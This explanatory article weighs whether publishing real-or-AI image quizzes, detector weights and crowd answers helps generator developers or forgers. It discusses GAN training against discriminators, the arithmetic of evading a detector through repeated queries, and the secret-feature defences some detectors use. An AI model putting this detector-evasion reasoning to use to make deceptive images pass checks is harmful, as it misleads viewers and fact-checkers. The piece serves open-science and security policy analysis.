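# Public tests of real versus AI-generated images as training signals for image generators

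## What public real-or-AI image tests reveal

In a real-or-AI test, people or computer programs try to tell which images in a set are photographs and which are AI-generated. Generators are models that produce images, usually from a text prompt. Examples include Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and the image tool in ChatGPT. A detector is a program that estimates whether an image is real or AI-generated. Universities, companies and individual researchers have put real-or-AI tests online, partly to measure how well the public can recognize AI-generated images and partly to encourage people to look at them more closely.

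Some evaluators worry that real-or-AI tests could inadvertently help companies that build image generators. The tests produce a list of the AI-generated images that fool people, and a company might learn something from that list. Whether it could depends a good deal on what the testers release.

### Four tests and their scores

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about a week of play on Microsoft's Real or Not quiz. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reported on Detect Fakes, a public website at Northwestern University. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) described a much smaller web experiment with pictures of men and women, and *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested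 adults on face portraits. Accuracy in the table is the share of correct answers, and random guessing would average 50%.

| Test | Images | People | Accuracy | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Real or Not (Roca and colleagues) | About 350 photographs and 700 AI images, including landscapes; mostly 2024 generators; 15 per game | About 12,500 people, 287,000 judgments | 62% | Aggregate results and sample images |
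| Northwestern's Detect Fakes (Kamali and colleagues) | 149 photographs and 450 AI images of people; generators available in early 2024; as many as the visitor likes | 37,568 people, 539,749 judgments in the main phase (50,444 and 749,828 in all) | 76% on AI images, 74% on photographs | Images, individual responses and code |
| Pavão | 120 images of men and women; Midjourney v7; 20 per session | 165 users, 233 sessions | 54% | All images with labels, and the results |
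| Kim and Kim | 70 photographs and 140 AI portraits; ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 as of July 2025; 20 per session | 1,664 adults (1,667 in the public release) | 85% | Individual responses, image metadata and the AI portraits |

Accuracy in these four tests does not fall consistently as the generators get newer. People did far better on Kim and Kim's portraits than on the Microsoft quiz, although the portraits came from generators about a year newer. Within the Microsoft quiz, some of the most deceptive images came from one of the oldest technologies, generative adversarial networks, a design from 2014. Players recognised fewer than half of the fake faces these networks produced. Roca and colleagues attribute this to style, because the networks learned from amateur-looking pictures and produce similar ones, whereas Midjourney and DALL-E 3 images tend to have a studio gloss that the public has come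 to recognise. Images from newer generators are presumably harder to spot when everything else is equal, as Roca and colleagues expected, but almost everything else differs between these four tests.

Image selection probably matters most. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic result, to test people on the hardest cases. Kamali and colleagues made more than 3,000 images, kept 450, and then excluded from the analysis every image that more than 90% of people identified correctly. To measure the effect of their selection, they generated 482 more images from the prompts behind 39 of the chosen ones and showed visitors all 482. The chosen images were harder to identify than 84% of the unselected ones. Where accuracy on the chosen image was between 30% and 50%, the gap was 31 percentage points. Some of that gap is luck, since an image singled out for having fooled many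 people will tend to be harder to identify than others from the same prompt, whoever chose it. The same generator and prompt can produce very different scores, depending on which image is used.

Kim and Kim describe no such stage. They gave each generator a real portrait, had it write a prompt describing the picture, and used that prompt to make one counterpart. Roca and colleagues at Microsoft mixed images with obvious flaws and difficult ones in proportions that varied from generator to generator, so they warn against using their error rates to rank generators.

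Landscapes were the hardest category in the Microsoft test, while the other three tests show only people. About two thirds of the images that Microsoft's players saw were AI-generated (193,779 of about 287,000), so a player who answered "AI" every time would have beaten the average player. The only three images with a success rate under 20% were real photographs. The hardest, at 12.6%, shows American troops in Afghanistan in strange light, with a helicopter's rotor blades frozen by a fast shutter.

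Accuracy also varied with the viewers' age. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) recomputed the human results from Kim and Kim's public data and found 88.5% accuracy among people in their twenties and 65.9% among people in their sixties. More than three quarters of the sample was under 40. Weighting the five age groups equally lowers Kim and Kim's overall accuracy from 85% to about 79%, which is still far above Pavão's 54%. The portraits were not trivially easy either, since the 19 AI models that Kim, Kim and colleagues tried on the same images scored between 58% and 93%. Kim and Kim caution that their result, which comes from one stimulus set from one month, does not show people improving over time.

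### What a test can publish

The last column of the table covers several kinds of material, which differ in their use to an outsider. Images released with an answer key, which identifies each one as real or AI-generated, are labelled examples that someone could use to train a detector. Images alone lack those labels. Outsiders can sometimes work out the key even if nobody posts it. Detect Fakes shows the right answer after each response, so a patient visitor could write the answers down. Kim and Kim gave no feedback in the scored part of their test, but the file structure of their public data shows which class each image belongs to. Even if a test's data isn't released, people can see more of its images by playing repeatedly. GeekWire's *Real or not* notes that people can retake the Microsoft quiz with new images.

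Test-takers' answers show how convincing each image was, which the answer key does not. An AI-generated image's fooling rate is the share of viewers who call it real. Some tests also collect written explanations. Detect Fakes gathered 34,675 comments, such as "Group looks pasted onto background."

Per-generator scores are averages over many images. In Kim and Kim's data, people correctly identified 80% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 89% of the Imagen 3 portraits. Developers of detectors also publish per-generator scores. *SSAFE* (2026), which presents a detector, reports 99.9% accuracy on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 94.2% on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. A generator's developer can see from these scores how its model compares with others, but not what to change.

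When a program takes the test, its makers may release its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or let anyone send it unlimited queries and see its verdicts. Releasing the weights reveals more, because anyone who has them can calculate how a small change to any pixel would shift the verdict, while someone with only queries has to try changes and see what happens.

### How a verdict can train a generator

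A training signal is any score or label that a developer uses to change a model's parameters. Image developers already have plenty of one kind. They show people two images, ask which is better, and train a reward model, a separate network that gives any image a score, to reproduce the choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ into the probability that people prefer image A:

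$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The developer trains the reward model to give images scores that make the recorded choices likely. The developer then adjusts the generator so that its images score higher.

*Fake it till You Make it* (2025) lists 137,000 image comparisons for the reward model ImageReward, 798,000 for HPS v2 and a million for PickScore. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used about 5 million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare the output of competing models. All of this preference data records which picture people liked better, and people can like a picture that is obviously artificial.

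Ban and colleagues also ran into a common problem with learned scores. When they trained a generator on a preference score alone, the score kept climbing while image quality levelled off and then fell. The generator had learned to raise the score in ways that did not please people. Careful studies therefore check the result with a held-out judge, a person or detector that played no part in training.

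One well-known method does use a real-or-fake verdict as its training signal, by design. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other and likened them to counterfeiters and police. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The other network, which they called the discriminator and which is a detector in all but name, takes an image and outputs $D$, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training adjusts $D$ to raise the following quantity and adjusts $G$ to lower it:

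$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real images $x$ and rises as $D$ gives them higher probabilities of being real, while the second is an average over generated images and rises as $D$ gives them lower ones. If $D$ gives a generated image a probability of 0.1, that image contributes log 0.9, or about −0.1, to the second average. If $G$ changes so that $D$ gives the image 0.9, the contribution drops to log 0.1, or about −2.3. $G$ therefore lowers the total by making images that $D$ rates as more likely to be real.

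Goodfellow and colleagues alternated between the two networks, one update for $D$ on a batch of real and generated images and then one for $G$. The update for $G$ runs backwards through $D$, so it carries more than a verdict. It includes a calculation of which changes to the image would have made the verdict more favourable. (Early in training, when $D$ rejects everything with confidence, that signal goes nearly flat, and they recommend training $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.)

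They also worked out where the contest ends. For a fixed generator, the best possible detector outputs

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ describe how likely the image $x$ is among real and generated images. If the generator matches reality exactly, the fraction is 1/2 everywhere and the detector can do no better than a coin. Pavão's users came close to that 50%, but the resemblance is loose. The proof concerns an ideal detector and networks of unlimited capacity. A human score near 50% shows only that people could not see a difference in the images they got.

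People taking a public quiz judge finished images. Unlike feedback from the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), their answers don't show how to improve an image, and they don't update as the generator changes. A published detector with fixed weights doesn't update either. Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator $G$ for long without updating the discriminator $D$, because $G$ can collapse onto a few outputs. *RealGen* (2025) applies the basic idea beyond GANs by using detector scores as a reward for a modern text-to-image generator.

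### One image, from prompt to fooling rate

Kamali and colleagues report enough detail to trace one image through the process. The team took a scenario from a real photograph, wrote a prompt for it, made an image in Stable Diffusion that was convincing enough to keep, and added it to the pool on the Detect Fakes site. Visitors who were shown the image chose between real and AI-generated, could tick a box if they had seen it before, and could type a reason for suspecting AI. (Kellogg School of Management's *AI-generated or Real?*, the site's current test, also asks how confident the visitor is.) The site then showed the correct answer and stored the response. Of the visitors who judged this image, 37% said it was AI-generated, so its accuracy was 37% and its fooling rate was 63%.

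The team later ran the same prompt through Stable Diffusion twelve more times and tested every image. The most convincing image had a fooling rate of 58% and the least convincing 17%, with a median of 41%.

A developer could use this record in more than one way. 63% of viewers took the chosen image for real, against 17% for the least convincing image from the same prompt. This is nearly the kind of pair used to train a reward model, except that it compares how real the images look rather than how good they look. Across the 39 prompts that the team re-ran, viewers' accuracy on the chosen image correlated at 0.53 with their average accuracy on the new versions, so some prompts give convincing pictures fairly regularly. This seems to depend on how easy the subject is, since a prompt for a faculty portrait worked better than one for an astronaut with her husband and two toddlers.

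Comments could serve as a list of faults to fix, but the list would be skewed toward anatomy and would miss many functional flaws, meaning things that could not work, such as slack guitar strings or a strap that melts into a jacket. By an automated count, 61% of comments mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned functional flaws. When the researchers went through the harder images themselves, they found functional flaws in 59% and anatomical flaws in 51%.

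The share of people an image fools can depend on how long they look at it. Kamali and colleagues varied the viewing time, and one image fooled 73% of viewers who had one second but only 30% of those who had twenty seconds.

### Fooled viewers and leaked answers

People who worry about tests "leaking" may mean either of two harms. A developer might tune a generator on the released material until its images fool more people, which would harm viewers who have never heard of the test. Or a detector's training data might have included the test's images and answers, so that it scores well by recall. Researchers call this second problem contamination. It misleads anyone who relies on the score, such as a newsroom choosing a detector, but it doesn't make generated images more convincing.

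The best evidence on contamination comes from language models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes optimising towards a benchmark, such as by practising on similar questions, from having the test questions themselves in the training data. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval, with their reference solutions, without being given any of them. Marking every leaked item wrong across 20 benchmarks cut its average score from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. For images, *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) searched large training collections for pictures from test sets and found some from every benchmark it examined, with identical copies mostly below 3% and near-identical ones reaching 7%. These figures don't show how much the overlap raised any score.

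AI models may also have trained on the answers to public real-or-AI tests. Kim and colleagues tested AI models on Kim and Kim's portraits in June and July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the main comparison with 92.8%, above the average for people in their twenties, and reached 94.3% in another run at its highest reasoning setting. However, the portraits had been online since August 2025, with their labels recoverable from public files, and Kim and colleagues could not rule out that the models had trained on them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI portraits but also called 23% of the real photographs AI-generated, which is weak evidence that it had not simply memorised all the answers. Kim and colleagues still published the models' judgments under scrambled codes and withheld the list linking the codes to the image files.

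The two harms require different material. Images and an answer key are enough to contaminate a detector. The key alone is of little use for tuning a generator because it does not show which fakes convince people, although a developer could train a detector on the labelled images and use its scores to tune the generator. Crowd answers do show which fakes convince people, but they add little for a detector that already has the key. Testers can still accurately measure a contaminated detector's performance by using new images. Testing with new images can also show that a generator has become better at fooling people, but it does not reverse that improvement.

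## The case for holding tests back

The best-developed argument for secrecy is about detectors rather than quizzes. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) argued that detection becomes easier to circumvent as it becomes more accessible. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups need detectors, and one that only a few large technology companies can run is of little use to them. But each new user also adds a chance for someone who makes deceptive images to learn what the detector catches.

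Leibowicz and her co-authors consulted ten people through the Partnership on AI, the nonprofit where she worked. Three worked in research and development at global media organisations, three in product management or policy at large technology companies, two in machine learning research, and two on human rights and misinformation. The group met for three one-hour workshops and had three weeks to comment on the initial ideas. The result is informed opinion about the situation at the end of 2020, mostly concerning video, and includes no experiment.

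One argument for holding tests back is that a public detector can help people evade it even if they never use it themselves. Leibowicz and colleagues give a fictional example in a conference poster. Researcher Roberta posts a new detector online, and a social network uses it to catch Bully Bob, a teenager who has made a deepfake of a classmate. Meanwhile, Open Ophelia, a student who works on free digital art software, uses the detector to make the software's output more realistic. Bob switches to Ophelia's software, and the network no longer catches him.

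Ophelia never meant to deceive anyone, and a company that makes a commercial image generator may not either. It could want realistic pictures for ordinary reasons and use a published detector, or a list of convincing fakes, much as Ophelia did. Its users would benefit whatever their intentions. Leibowicz and colleagues make a similar point about GANs, that thousands of engineers who train a generator against a discriminator are in effect working to defeat detection.

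They also question the principle, common in computer security, that secrecy is a poor defence. They point out that fraud prevention often relies on temporary secrecy.

### Five levels of exposure

How much an adversary can learn from a detector depends on how its owner makes it available. Leibowicz and colleagues distinguish five levels of exposure, which the table lists from highest to lowest. They wrote only about detectors, so the last column is an inference about what each level would mean for a real-or-AI test.

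| Level | What outsiders get | What Leibowicz and colleagues expect | Nearest equivalent for a real-or-AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly shared trained model | The working detector, including its weights | Any determined adversary can hide the traces it looks for | All images, the answer key and every crowd answer |
| Open access queries | Verdicts on nearly unlimited images of their choice | A determined adversary eventually finds something that passes | A site where anyone can upload images for the public to judge |
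| Public untrained model | A full description without the weights | Only people who can do original research can rebuild it | The method, without images or answers |
| Controlled access service | A limited number of queries, for approved users | Trusted parties can share results without much loss | Data for vetted researchers only |
| Private use | Nothing, perhaps not even the knowledge that it exists | Hardest to circumvent, but still poor on unfamiliar kinds of fake | An internal test with no published results |

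The comparison fits least well in the top row. A trained detector can classify any image, including one from a generator built after the detector's release, whereas crowd answers cover only the images the crowd saw. None of the four tests described earlier accepts images from outsiders, so a developer can see how people judged an older model's images but can't get their judgments of a new model's. To estimate those, it would have to train a model to predict the crowd's answers, which is harder than downloading a detector. A fully published quiz therefore helps a developer less than a fully published detector does.

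Secrecy does not guarantee accuracy either. Leibowicz and colleagues cite the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a Facebook-funded competition held in 2020. The entry that ranked first on videos Facebook had made for the competition scored about 83%, but it scored about 57% and ranked 905th on videos from the platform's users. The best entry on the users' videos scored about 65%, where guessing would score 50%. Nobody had made those videos to evade a detector. Because unfamiliar material alone can reduce a detector's accuracy that much, a drop in accuracy after publication is weak evidence that anyone has exploited the publication.

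### What a response gives away

An adversary can also learn from what happens after a detector catches something. Leibowicz and colleagues rank the possible responses by how much they reveal:

- **Strongest signal:** a platform removes, labels or demotes the item immediately.
- **Strong signal:** the platform acts on the item after a delay, someone calls it out in public, or the authorities use it as evidence against its creator.
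- **Weak signal:** the platform acts against a user or group after a delay, without identifying the item that prompted it.
- **No signal:** the platform only counts such items in aggregate.

Explaining how the detector caught the item reveals even more, although people may trust a verdict less without an explanation.

The scale fits quizzes fairly well, though Leibowicz and colleagues did not apply it to them. The answers recorded for each image are a strong signal because they identify particular images, and written comments add explanations. An average for each generator is a weak signal, and a single accuracy figure for the whole test provides almost no signal. By this measure, the aggregate results from Microsoft's quiz are a much weaker signal than the individual responses from Detect Fakes.

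Delay matters for quizzes too. Kamali and colleagues used generators available in early 2024 and published in 2025. By then, developers might have replaced those models.

The instant feedback on Detect Fakes looks like the strongest signal of all, but it reveals only the answer key. Leibowicz and colleagues evidently saw little danger in a key by itself, since their poster includes a small real-or-AI test of portraits with the answers printed on it. (Three of the portraits are of the authors and the rest are synthetic.)

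### A thousand variations

Leibowicz and colleagues write that an adversary who can freely query a detector that is 99.9% accurate can defeat it by testing an average of 1,000 variations of the same item.

The arithmetic is simple if 99.9% is the share of fakes that the detector catches. Let $p$ be the share that it misses, and suppose that every attempt is an independent draw. The number of attempts $N$ up to and including the first miss then averages

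$$E[N]=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}=\frac{1}{p}$$

With $p = 0.001$, this average is 1,000 attempts. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

However, variations of one image are not independent draws. They share a subject, a composition and most of their pixels, so a detector that catches one tends to catch the others. Suppose that half of all fakes have a 0.19% chance of evading the detector on each variation, and the other half have a 0.01% chance. The detector still misses one fake in 1,000 overall, but the adversary now needs an average of 526 attempts for an image from the first half and 10,000 for one from the second, or about 5,300 across all images. In the extreme case, the detector misses every variation of one image in 1,000 and catches every variation of the other 999, so making more small variations of a caught image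 doesn't help.

Other considerations lower the number of attempts. An adversary who doesn't need one exact picture can start again with a new one, which brings the average back toward 1,000. Someone who learns from each verdict will usually need fewer attempts than someone who guesses. The 99.9% detection rate also applies only to the fakes used to test the detector, which may do worse on altered ones. Even for unaltered fakes, 99.9% is generous. SSAFE reported 94.2% for images from GPT-Image-1, and at that rate the same formula gives about 17 attempts. The figure of 1,000 is therefore an illustration, but unlimited free queries still favour a patient adversary unless the detector's verdicts change unusually little between attempts.

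Fooling people does not require such a search. Visitors to Detect Fakes were wrong about AI-generated images 24% of the time, so the formula gives about four attempts to fool one of them.

### The eye-blink detector

In one early case, a published detection method seemed to lose its value within weeks. In June 2018 the University at Albany (2018) announced that Siwei Lyu, Ming-Ching Chang and Yuezun Li had found a way to expose deepfake videos by how often the people in them blink. Their paper was called *In Ictu Oculi*.

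In *Detecting ‘Deepfake’ Videos in the Blink of an Eye*, Lyu explained why blink rates could reveal deepfakes. Healthy adults blink every two to ten seconds. Deepfake software learned faces from photographs on the internet, and few people publish photographs of themselves with their eyes shut, so the fakes blinked too rarely. Lyu reported a detection rate above 95%. He also warned that better training data would eventually remove the flaw.

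*Detecting Fake Videos* (Schneier, 2018) quoted a Wired report that, a few weeks after the team put a draft of the paper online, it received anonymous emails with links to deepfakes that blinked more normally. Lyu wrote in The Conversation in June 2019 that his group could once detect deepfakes by their lack of blinking but that the latest generation "has adapted", though he did not say why. Three months later, in *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, Lyu (2019) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that attackers seemed to have the advantage because they can adjust their generators whenever a new detection method becomes public.

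The emails show that fakes with better blinking existed a few weeks after publication, but not that anyone made them in response to the paper. The timing fits that explanation, and whoever sent the emails evidently knew about the research. Wired did not report whether the detector misjudged the fakes.

Developers also had reason to make deepfakes blink whether or not anyone was using blinking for detection, because a face that hardly ever blinks looks odd to ordinary viewers. IFLScience reported in 2018 that Stanford researchers had a new algorithm that included blinking and planned to present it that August. They had almost certainly built it without help from the Albany paper. Publication of that paper may have hurried some hobbyists along, but it probably wasn't the main reason deepfakes began to blink.

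A later cue from Lyu's group had a similar history. In an interview from about 2022, replayed on Forcepoint's *Back from the Archives*, Lyu described looking at reflections in the eyes of GAN-generated faces. A real person's two eyes reflect nearly the same scene, but in those images they often didn't. He said newer GANs had largely fixed this, which he attributed to more training data. In the same interview he also blamed his own field's habit of publishing its methods, which the makers of fakes can use to improve. Both explanations could be true, and this case doesn't show how much each contributed. By January 2026, according to Lyu's account for the University at Buffalo (2026), video models were producing stable faces without the warping around the eyes and jawline that once gave deepfakes away. It is hard to attribute such broad progress to a few papers on detection.

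Lyu did not always publish straight away. In 2018 his team was keeping a more effective technique to itself to preserve a small lead over the forgers. "I'd rather hold off at least for a little bit," he says in Naked Security's *DARPA takes aim at deepfake forgeries*. The one reader comment below the article complains that the coverage shows forgers where to improve. Lyu's reasoning supports delay, not permanent secrecy, and Leibowicz and colleagues likewise stop short of recommending that everyone keep detectors private.

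### Labels that show what to fix

The same worry appears in recent work on still images. *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced X-AIGD, a benchmark that marks visible flaws in AI-generated images. Twelve annotators outlined the flaws in images from 13 generators and sorted them into seven categories, from unnatural textures to violations of physics. Three annotators worked on each image in turn, and the final set contains 3,035 annotated images.

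These labels would be more useful to a developer than a fooling rate, because they show which part of the picture to fix. Xiao and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that people could misuse such tools to refine generators and make images "even more realistic and harder to detect". They also promise to share all the material others need to reproduce the work, so they evidently judged the risk worth taking.

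Xiao and colleagues warn of a possible misuse, but they did not tune a generator on the labels, so they did not measure how much it would improve. There is no such measurement behind Lyu's testimony or the detection dilemma either. Still, other researchers openly do something similar. Xiao and colleagues note that earlier projects collected such labels to give feedback for tuning generators or to guide repairs to generated images. Those projects concentrated on flaws that spoil an image's quality, whereas X-AIGD covers a wider range of clues that an image is fake.

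Anyone who used the labels this way might fool people without fooling detectors. Xiao and colleagues ran seven existing detectors on their images and found no significant correlation between detector accuracy and image quality. The detectors also weren't consistently better at catching images with visible flaws than images without any. They mostly relied on features that people don't notice. If a developer removed the visible flaws and left those features alone, people would have fewer clues that an image was generated, but these detectors would probably do about as well as before. Detectors that look for the same flaws as people do would be more likely to become less accurate.

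## The case for publishing tests in full

Two groups favour publishing real-or-AI tests in full, for largely different reasons. Researchers who work on detection want outsiders to check their tests and build on them, and they accept some risk that generator developers will also learn from the material. People who build generators want to know what makes their images look artificial, so they see it as a benefit when a test helps a generator improve.

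### What outsiders can check

A test's answer key can be wrong. A photograph from the internet may itself be AI-generated, and if the test labels it real, viewers who recognise it as generated will be marked wrong. Small errors matter when scores are high. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 99%, and a detector that scores 99.9% must match at least nine in ten of the wrong labels. When very few people recognise a photograph as real, as happened with the hardest one in the Microsoft quiz, the photograph may just look AI-generated, or its label may be wrong. Outsiders can investigate only if they have the image and know where it came from.

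Publishing a test in full also lets outsiders look for bias in the choice of images. In *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization*, Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues (2026) introduced AUDITS, a public set of 530,640 images, about 87% of which contain AI edits. They measured how often a detector gives an edited pixel a higher suspicion score than an untouched one, so guessing gives 50%. A detector called MMFusion, which they trained on everyday photographs, scored 96.7% on similar photographs but 88.6% on news photographs edited with the same tools. They suspect that detectors partly learn to treat an unfamiliar source as a sign of editing. If so, a real-or-AI test that takes all its photographs from one source could reward detectors for recognising that source, and outsiders would not notice without the images.

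Public images also let researchers check whether a result holds on other test sets. Nichols and colleagues tried two other detectors, PSCC-Net and DOLOS, on two older public sets. PSCC-Net scored 78.0% to DOLOS's 55.6% on one set, but 46.7% to 52.9% on the other, so a newsroom that had seen only one comparison might have picked the wrong detector. *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) combined five public benchmarks of visible flaws in AI-generated people, such as distorted hands. Many of the detectors that other teams had trained to find such flaws did worse on benchmarks they had not been trained on.

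These checks needed the images and their labels, but not a record of which images fooled people. Individual answers matter for other checks, such as the later reanalysis of Kim and Kim's data that showed how accuracy varied with age. Auditing is therefore a strong reason to publish the images and answer key, but a weaker reason to publish the crowd's answers, which would be most useful for tuning a generator.

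### Small newsrooms and powerful adversaries

Leibowicz and colleagues, who set out the case for caution, also describe the harm too much caution would do. If researchers share too little, fewer people will work on detection and most defenders won't get the latest advances. Restrictions may protect detectors in wealthy countries while leaving journalists in poorer ones with almost nothing. Some people might prefer this unequal access to a detector that no longer works anywhere, which Leibowicz and colleagues consider a plausible result of no restrictions. They add that a tool does little for people who aren't trained to use it, so publication alone won't equip a small newsroom.

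Secrecy may also fail against the adversaries people fear most. One of the fictional characters in their paper, Nation-state Nancy, runs a secret military team with its own machine learning researchers. Her team can rebuild a detector from a published description, and it has stolen a reporter's password to a private detector by recording keystrokes on the reporter's laptop. Keeping a detector private would hinder Nancy less than it would a student.

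Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) reply in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that we should count all potential wrongdoers, including those with far fewer resources than a state. Publication most helps people who have the skill to use a finding but could not have made it themselves. Nancy is too capable to gain much, and someone who can't train a model gains little from a list of convincing fakes. People in between could gain a good deal. Large image companies, like Nancy, would probably gain little, because they can run their own tests.

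Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish the same thing. They recommend asking which policy the whole field should follow. This weakens the argument that a tester can release crowd answers because Detect Fakes has already released some.

### The AUDITS release statement

Nichols and colleagues accept the risk in a short ethics statement. They write that people could misuse the dataset for "training even more sophisticated falsification methods", but that drawing attention to the problem should help experts build defences.

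Each edited image comes with a mask showing which part the tool was told to change. A defender can use the masks to train a detector that locates the edited area. The masks are less useful to a forger, who already knows what was edited.

The dataset also includes judgments close to crowd answers. Nichols and colleagues asked 1,829 online workers whether the edited objects in 4,950 images looked realistic, with three workers judging each image. They used majority votes to sort 1,905 images into a high-quality group and 1,507 into a low-quality group. A developer could train a reward model on those labels. The model might help a generator fool people more than detectors, since the scores of the four detectors in the study usually differed by no more than about two points between the groups.

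Nichols and colleagues measured some of the benefit to defenders. A detector trained only on DEFACTO, an older set of conventional edits, did much worse on AI edits than the same detector trained on AUDITS, although those AI edits also came from AUDITS. They did not measure how much AUDITS would help a forger, so how they weigh that risk against the benefit is still a judgement.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

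Researchers who publish in full often borrow an argument from computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy or cause trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon later put it as "The enemy knows the system being used." Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace how this became the consensus among security researchers. They concede that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but object to relying on secrecy as the main defence.

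*WaveFake* (2021), which released a dataset of AI-generated speech, uses the principle to justify publication. The paper argues that attackers will adapt to any defence, so withholding research mostly hurts other researchers. Its example is AES, the encryption standard that the US government uses. Anyone can read how AES works, but it still protects a message as long as the key stays secret.

A cipher can stay secure when its design is public because its key is secret. An AES key has at least 128 bits, so there are at least $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible keys, and a nearly correct guess is as useless as any other wrong one. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it and keep the design.

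A detector's weights are a bit like a key because they are a long list of numbers that its owner can keep secret. *Increased security through open source* (2008) discusses whether Kerckhoffs's principle covers only a system's design or also its implementation. If it covers only the design, a detector's owner could publish the method and withhold the weights. But an attacker without the weights can train a similar detector, learn to fool it, and hope that the same images fool the original. A rough copy may be good enough for this, and replacing the original's weights means training it again.

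*Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2018) proposed a better candidate. Its detector uses only $k$ of the $n$ features it can measure in an image. The detector's owner picks those $k$ at random and keeps the choice secret, but the attacker may know everything else, including the training data.

The simplest version of their model shows the trade-off. Suppose the features are independent, and that each averages $\mu$ in manipulated images and $-\mu$ in originals, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The detector's error rate is then the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

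$$z_k=\frac{\mu\sqrt{k}}{\sigma}$$

If all 500 features give $z=4$, the detector errs on about 0.003% of images. A random 125 of them give $z=2$ and an error rate of 2.3%. Real features overlap, so dropping some reduces accuracy less than this, and Chen and colleagues found a negligible loss in their experiments. The benefit is that the attacker doesn't know which features the detector uses. If he shifts all 500 equally until the full detector only just passes the image, a detector using the secret 125 will still catch it about half the time. To lower that risk, he has to alter the image more.

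There are more than $10^{120}$ ways to choose 125 features from 500, far more than there are 128-bit AES keys, but the choice is a much weaker secret than an AES key. All those subsets respond to the same alterations, so a large enough change can defeat most of them even if the attacker never learns which one is in use. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't query the detector, because its verdicts could reveal the chosen features. They tested random feature selection on two conventional kinds of image processing, median filtering and a contrast adjustment. *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors* (2019) extended it to neural networks.

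Fresh images are closer to a key in this sense than a quiz's answer key is, because testers could replace a batch that leaked. They could publish their prompts, their scoring method and every old image, and keep only the next batch secret until people had judged it. An answer key doesn't qualify, because once it leaks, the quiz's images can't be used again.

Fresh images protect the score, but each batch needs new photographs and new viewers. A batch that happens to be difficult can also make it look as if generators have improved. Testers would have to repeat some images, or choose them all by a fixed random procedure, to tell a harder batch from better generators. New batches still don't undo what a developer has learned from old ones, because nobody can change the public's eyesight.

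### Finding flaws and fixing them

A different argument from computer security needs no key. Openness lets well-meaning people find flaws before attackers do. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, proved a version of this with game theory. In their model, hackers choose which system to examine, and whoever finds a flaw first wins. Hacker $i$, with skill $s_i$, wins with probability

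$$p_i=\frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_j w(s_j)}$$

where $w$ is a weight that rises with skill and the sum covers everyone examining that system. Open systems cost nothing to examine and closed ones cost something. Attackers usually gain more from a flaw than defenders do, since they can sell or exploit it.

Suppose finding a flaw first is worth 10 to an attacker and 3 to a defender, and examining a closed system takes effort equivalent to 4. The defender won't look even if certain to find the flaw first, while the attacker will look whenever the chance of doing so exceeds 40%. Closing the system therefore drives away the people who would have reported the flaw. Park and Park show that, with enough hackers, attackers are more likely to be the first to find flaws in a closed system than in an open one.

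A real-or-AI test that anyone can download fits the description of an open system well. But a defender's win counts as a success in the model on the assumption that someone can then fix the discovered flaw, which Shevlane and Dafoe had already questioned. Software companies can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. But when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, they exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is useful and hard to give up. If a quiz shows that people are too trusting of a certain kind of portrait, that flaw is similarly hard to fix.

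Retraining a detector is easier than changing people's habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a language model that writes fake news articles and can also detect them. When its developers filtered out the articles it caught, the rest were harder to detect, but the detector could recover if it trained on many of them. A defender could likewise retrain an image detector on images that had evaded it, but would need to collect enough of them first and repeat the work whenever the attacker adapted.

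Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does less for security than publishing software flaws, and sometimes does net harm. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still make publication the better choice.

### Realism as a goal

People who build generators consider an image that looks fake defective. *RealGen*, for example, describes images "indistinguishable from reality" as the field's original goal and treats oily-looking skin as a fault for detectors to measure. The paper argues that preference data can't measure realism, because a candid snapshot may look entirely real and still lose to a prettier picture.

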